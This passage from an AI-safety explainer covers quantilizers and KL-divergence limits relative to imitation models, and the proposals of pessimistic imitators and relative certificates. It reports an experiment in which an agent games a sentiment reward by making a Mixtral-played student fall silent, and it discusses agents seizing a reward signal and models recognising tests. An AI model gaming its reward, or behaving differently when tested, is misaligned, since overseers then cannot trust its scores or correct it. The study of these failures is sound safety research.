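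A quantilizer can outperform the people whose behavior forms its base policy, because it picks from the best actions they might take. But to reliably choose something they would do once in a million attempts, it needs a q of about one in a million, which raises the limit on expected harm to a million times that of the base policy. It can never choose an action that the base policy would never take. The limit also stays at 1/q times the base policy's expected harm only if the quantilizer chooses whole plans. If it makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 each time, the limit rises to 10¹⁰ times the base policy's expected harm.

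### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Developers usually have only a model trained to imitate trusted behaviour. Language-model training, for example, often limits the new model's KL divergence from one that learned to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a limit can fail to control a capable agent.

A policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose doctors would never give a particular overdose, but a model trained on their records cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the doctors. If the overdose earns a high reward, a limit of 9.3 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms) on divergence from the model would allow the agent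 to give it every time. Xu and colleagues measured about that much divergence after ordinary training.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The proof has three main steps:

1. Take any program that fits the past behaviour. A slightly longer program acts the same way until some new event occurs, and then switches to pursuing the reward.
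2. If the switch adds Δ bits of code, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The event has never happened, so no past data can lower this ratio.
3. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^−Δ share of its predictions. An agent can adopt that behaviour completely at a divergence of at most about Δ bits.

If the extra code took only 30 bits, for example, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and a limit of 21 nats would let the agent make the switch certain. The switch counts against the limit only once, and the agent can then pursue the reward for the rest of its lifetime. This matters if the reward is flawed, such as when the agent could maximize it by taking control of the reward signal.

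More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's divergence came from its first few empty replies, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the pattern had begun.

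Under a limit of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data respond with repeated silence even that often, so the agent's behavior was probably further from real people's than from Mixtral's. A separate language model chose the original Mixtral's conversations over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

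The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run. The experiment showed that silence was a simple behaviour, but it did not test the theory's prediction that reward-seeking in general is also simple enough for an imitator to assign it meaningful probability. KL limits can also work well on current models, as they did in Xu and colleagues' summarisation experiment. Cohen and colleagues' warning is mainly about stronger agents, which would be better at finding the behaviours that an imitator fails to rule out.

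One proposal is to replace the model that imitates a trusted person with a pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. If these lowest probabilities add up to only 0.7 across all actions, the system asks a person for help in the other 30% of cases. As long as the plausible models include the correct one, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person.

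Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it would limit performance. They expect it to allow systems somewhat better than people, but not the best possible.

### Where a relative certificate would still help

A relative certificate could have detected the silent teacher. The agent stayed within its KL limit, but it would have failed a held-out comparison with the original Mixtral, scored by the separate judge, after a few dozen conversations. The comparison would have worked because the judge's score differed from the one used in training, and because a bad conversation was harmless and easy to repeat.

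These conditions can also hold for systems far beyond human ability. If an outcome is frequent, measurable and reversible, a developer can test whether each new version is at least as good as the last, even if no one understands how it works. Such outcomes include the share of programs that run correctly, the number of games won and the rate of a known type of error. The chain of certificates then works as intended, and the certified systems can exceed human performance on those measures.

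The other premises need evidence that comparisons of average scores can't provide:

- To find harms that the score leaves out, people have to examine the system's work directly, including work that is hard to check.
- For rare disasters, the developer needs reasons to believe that the system cannot cause them, such as strict limits on what it can access.
- If the model may recognise tests, the developer has to monitor it in real use or study its internal workings.
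- For the first baseline, someone has to decide what level of harm is acceptable, whatever the previous system did.
- When the records may leave out important causes, only an experiment will do. For the AI Clinician, this means randomly assigning patients to treatment with or without its advice.
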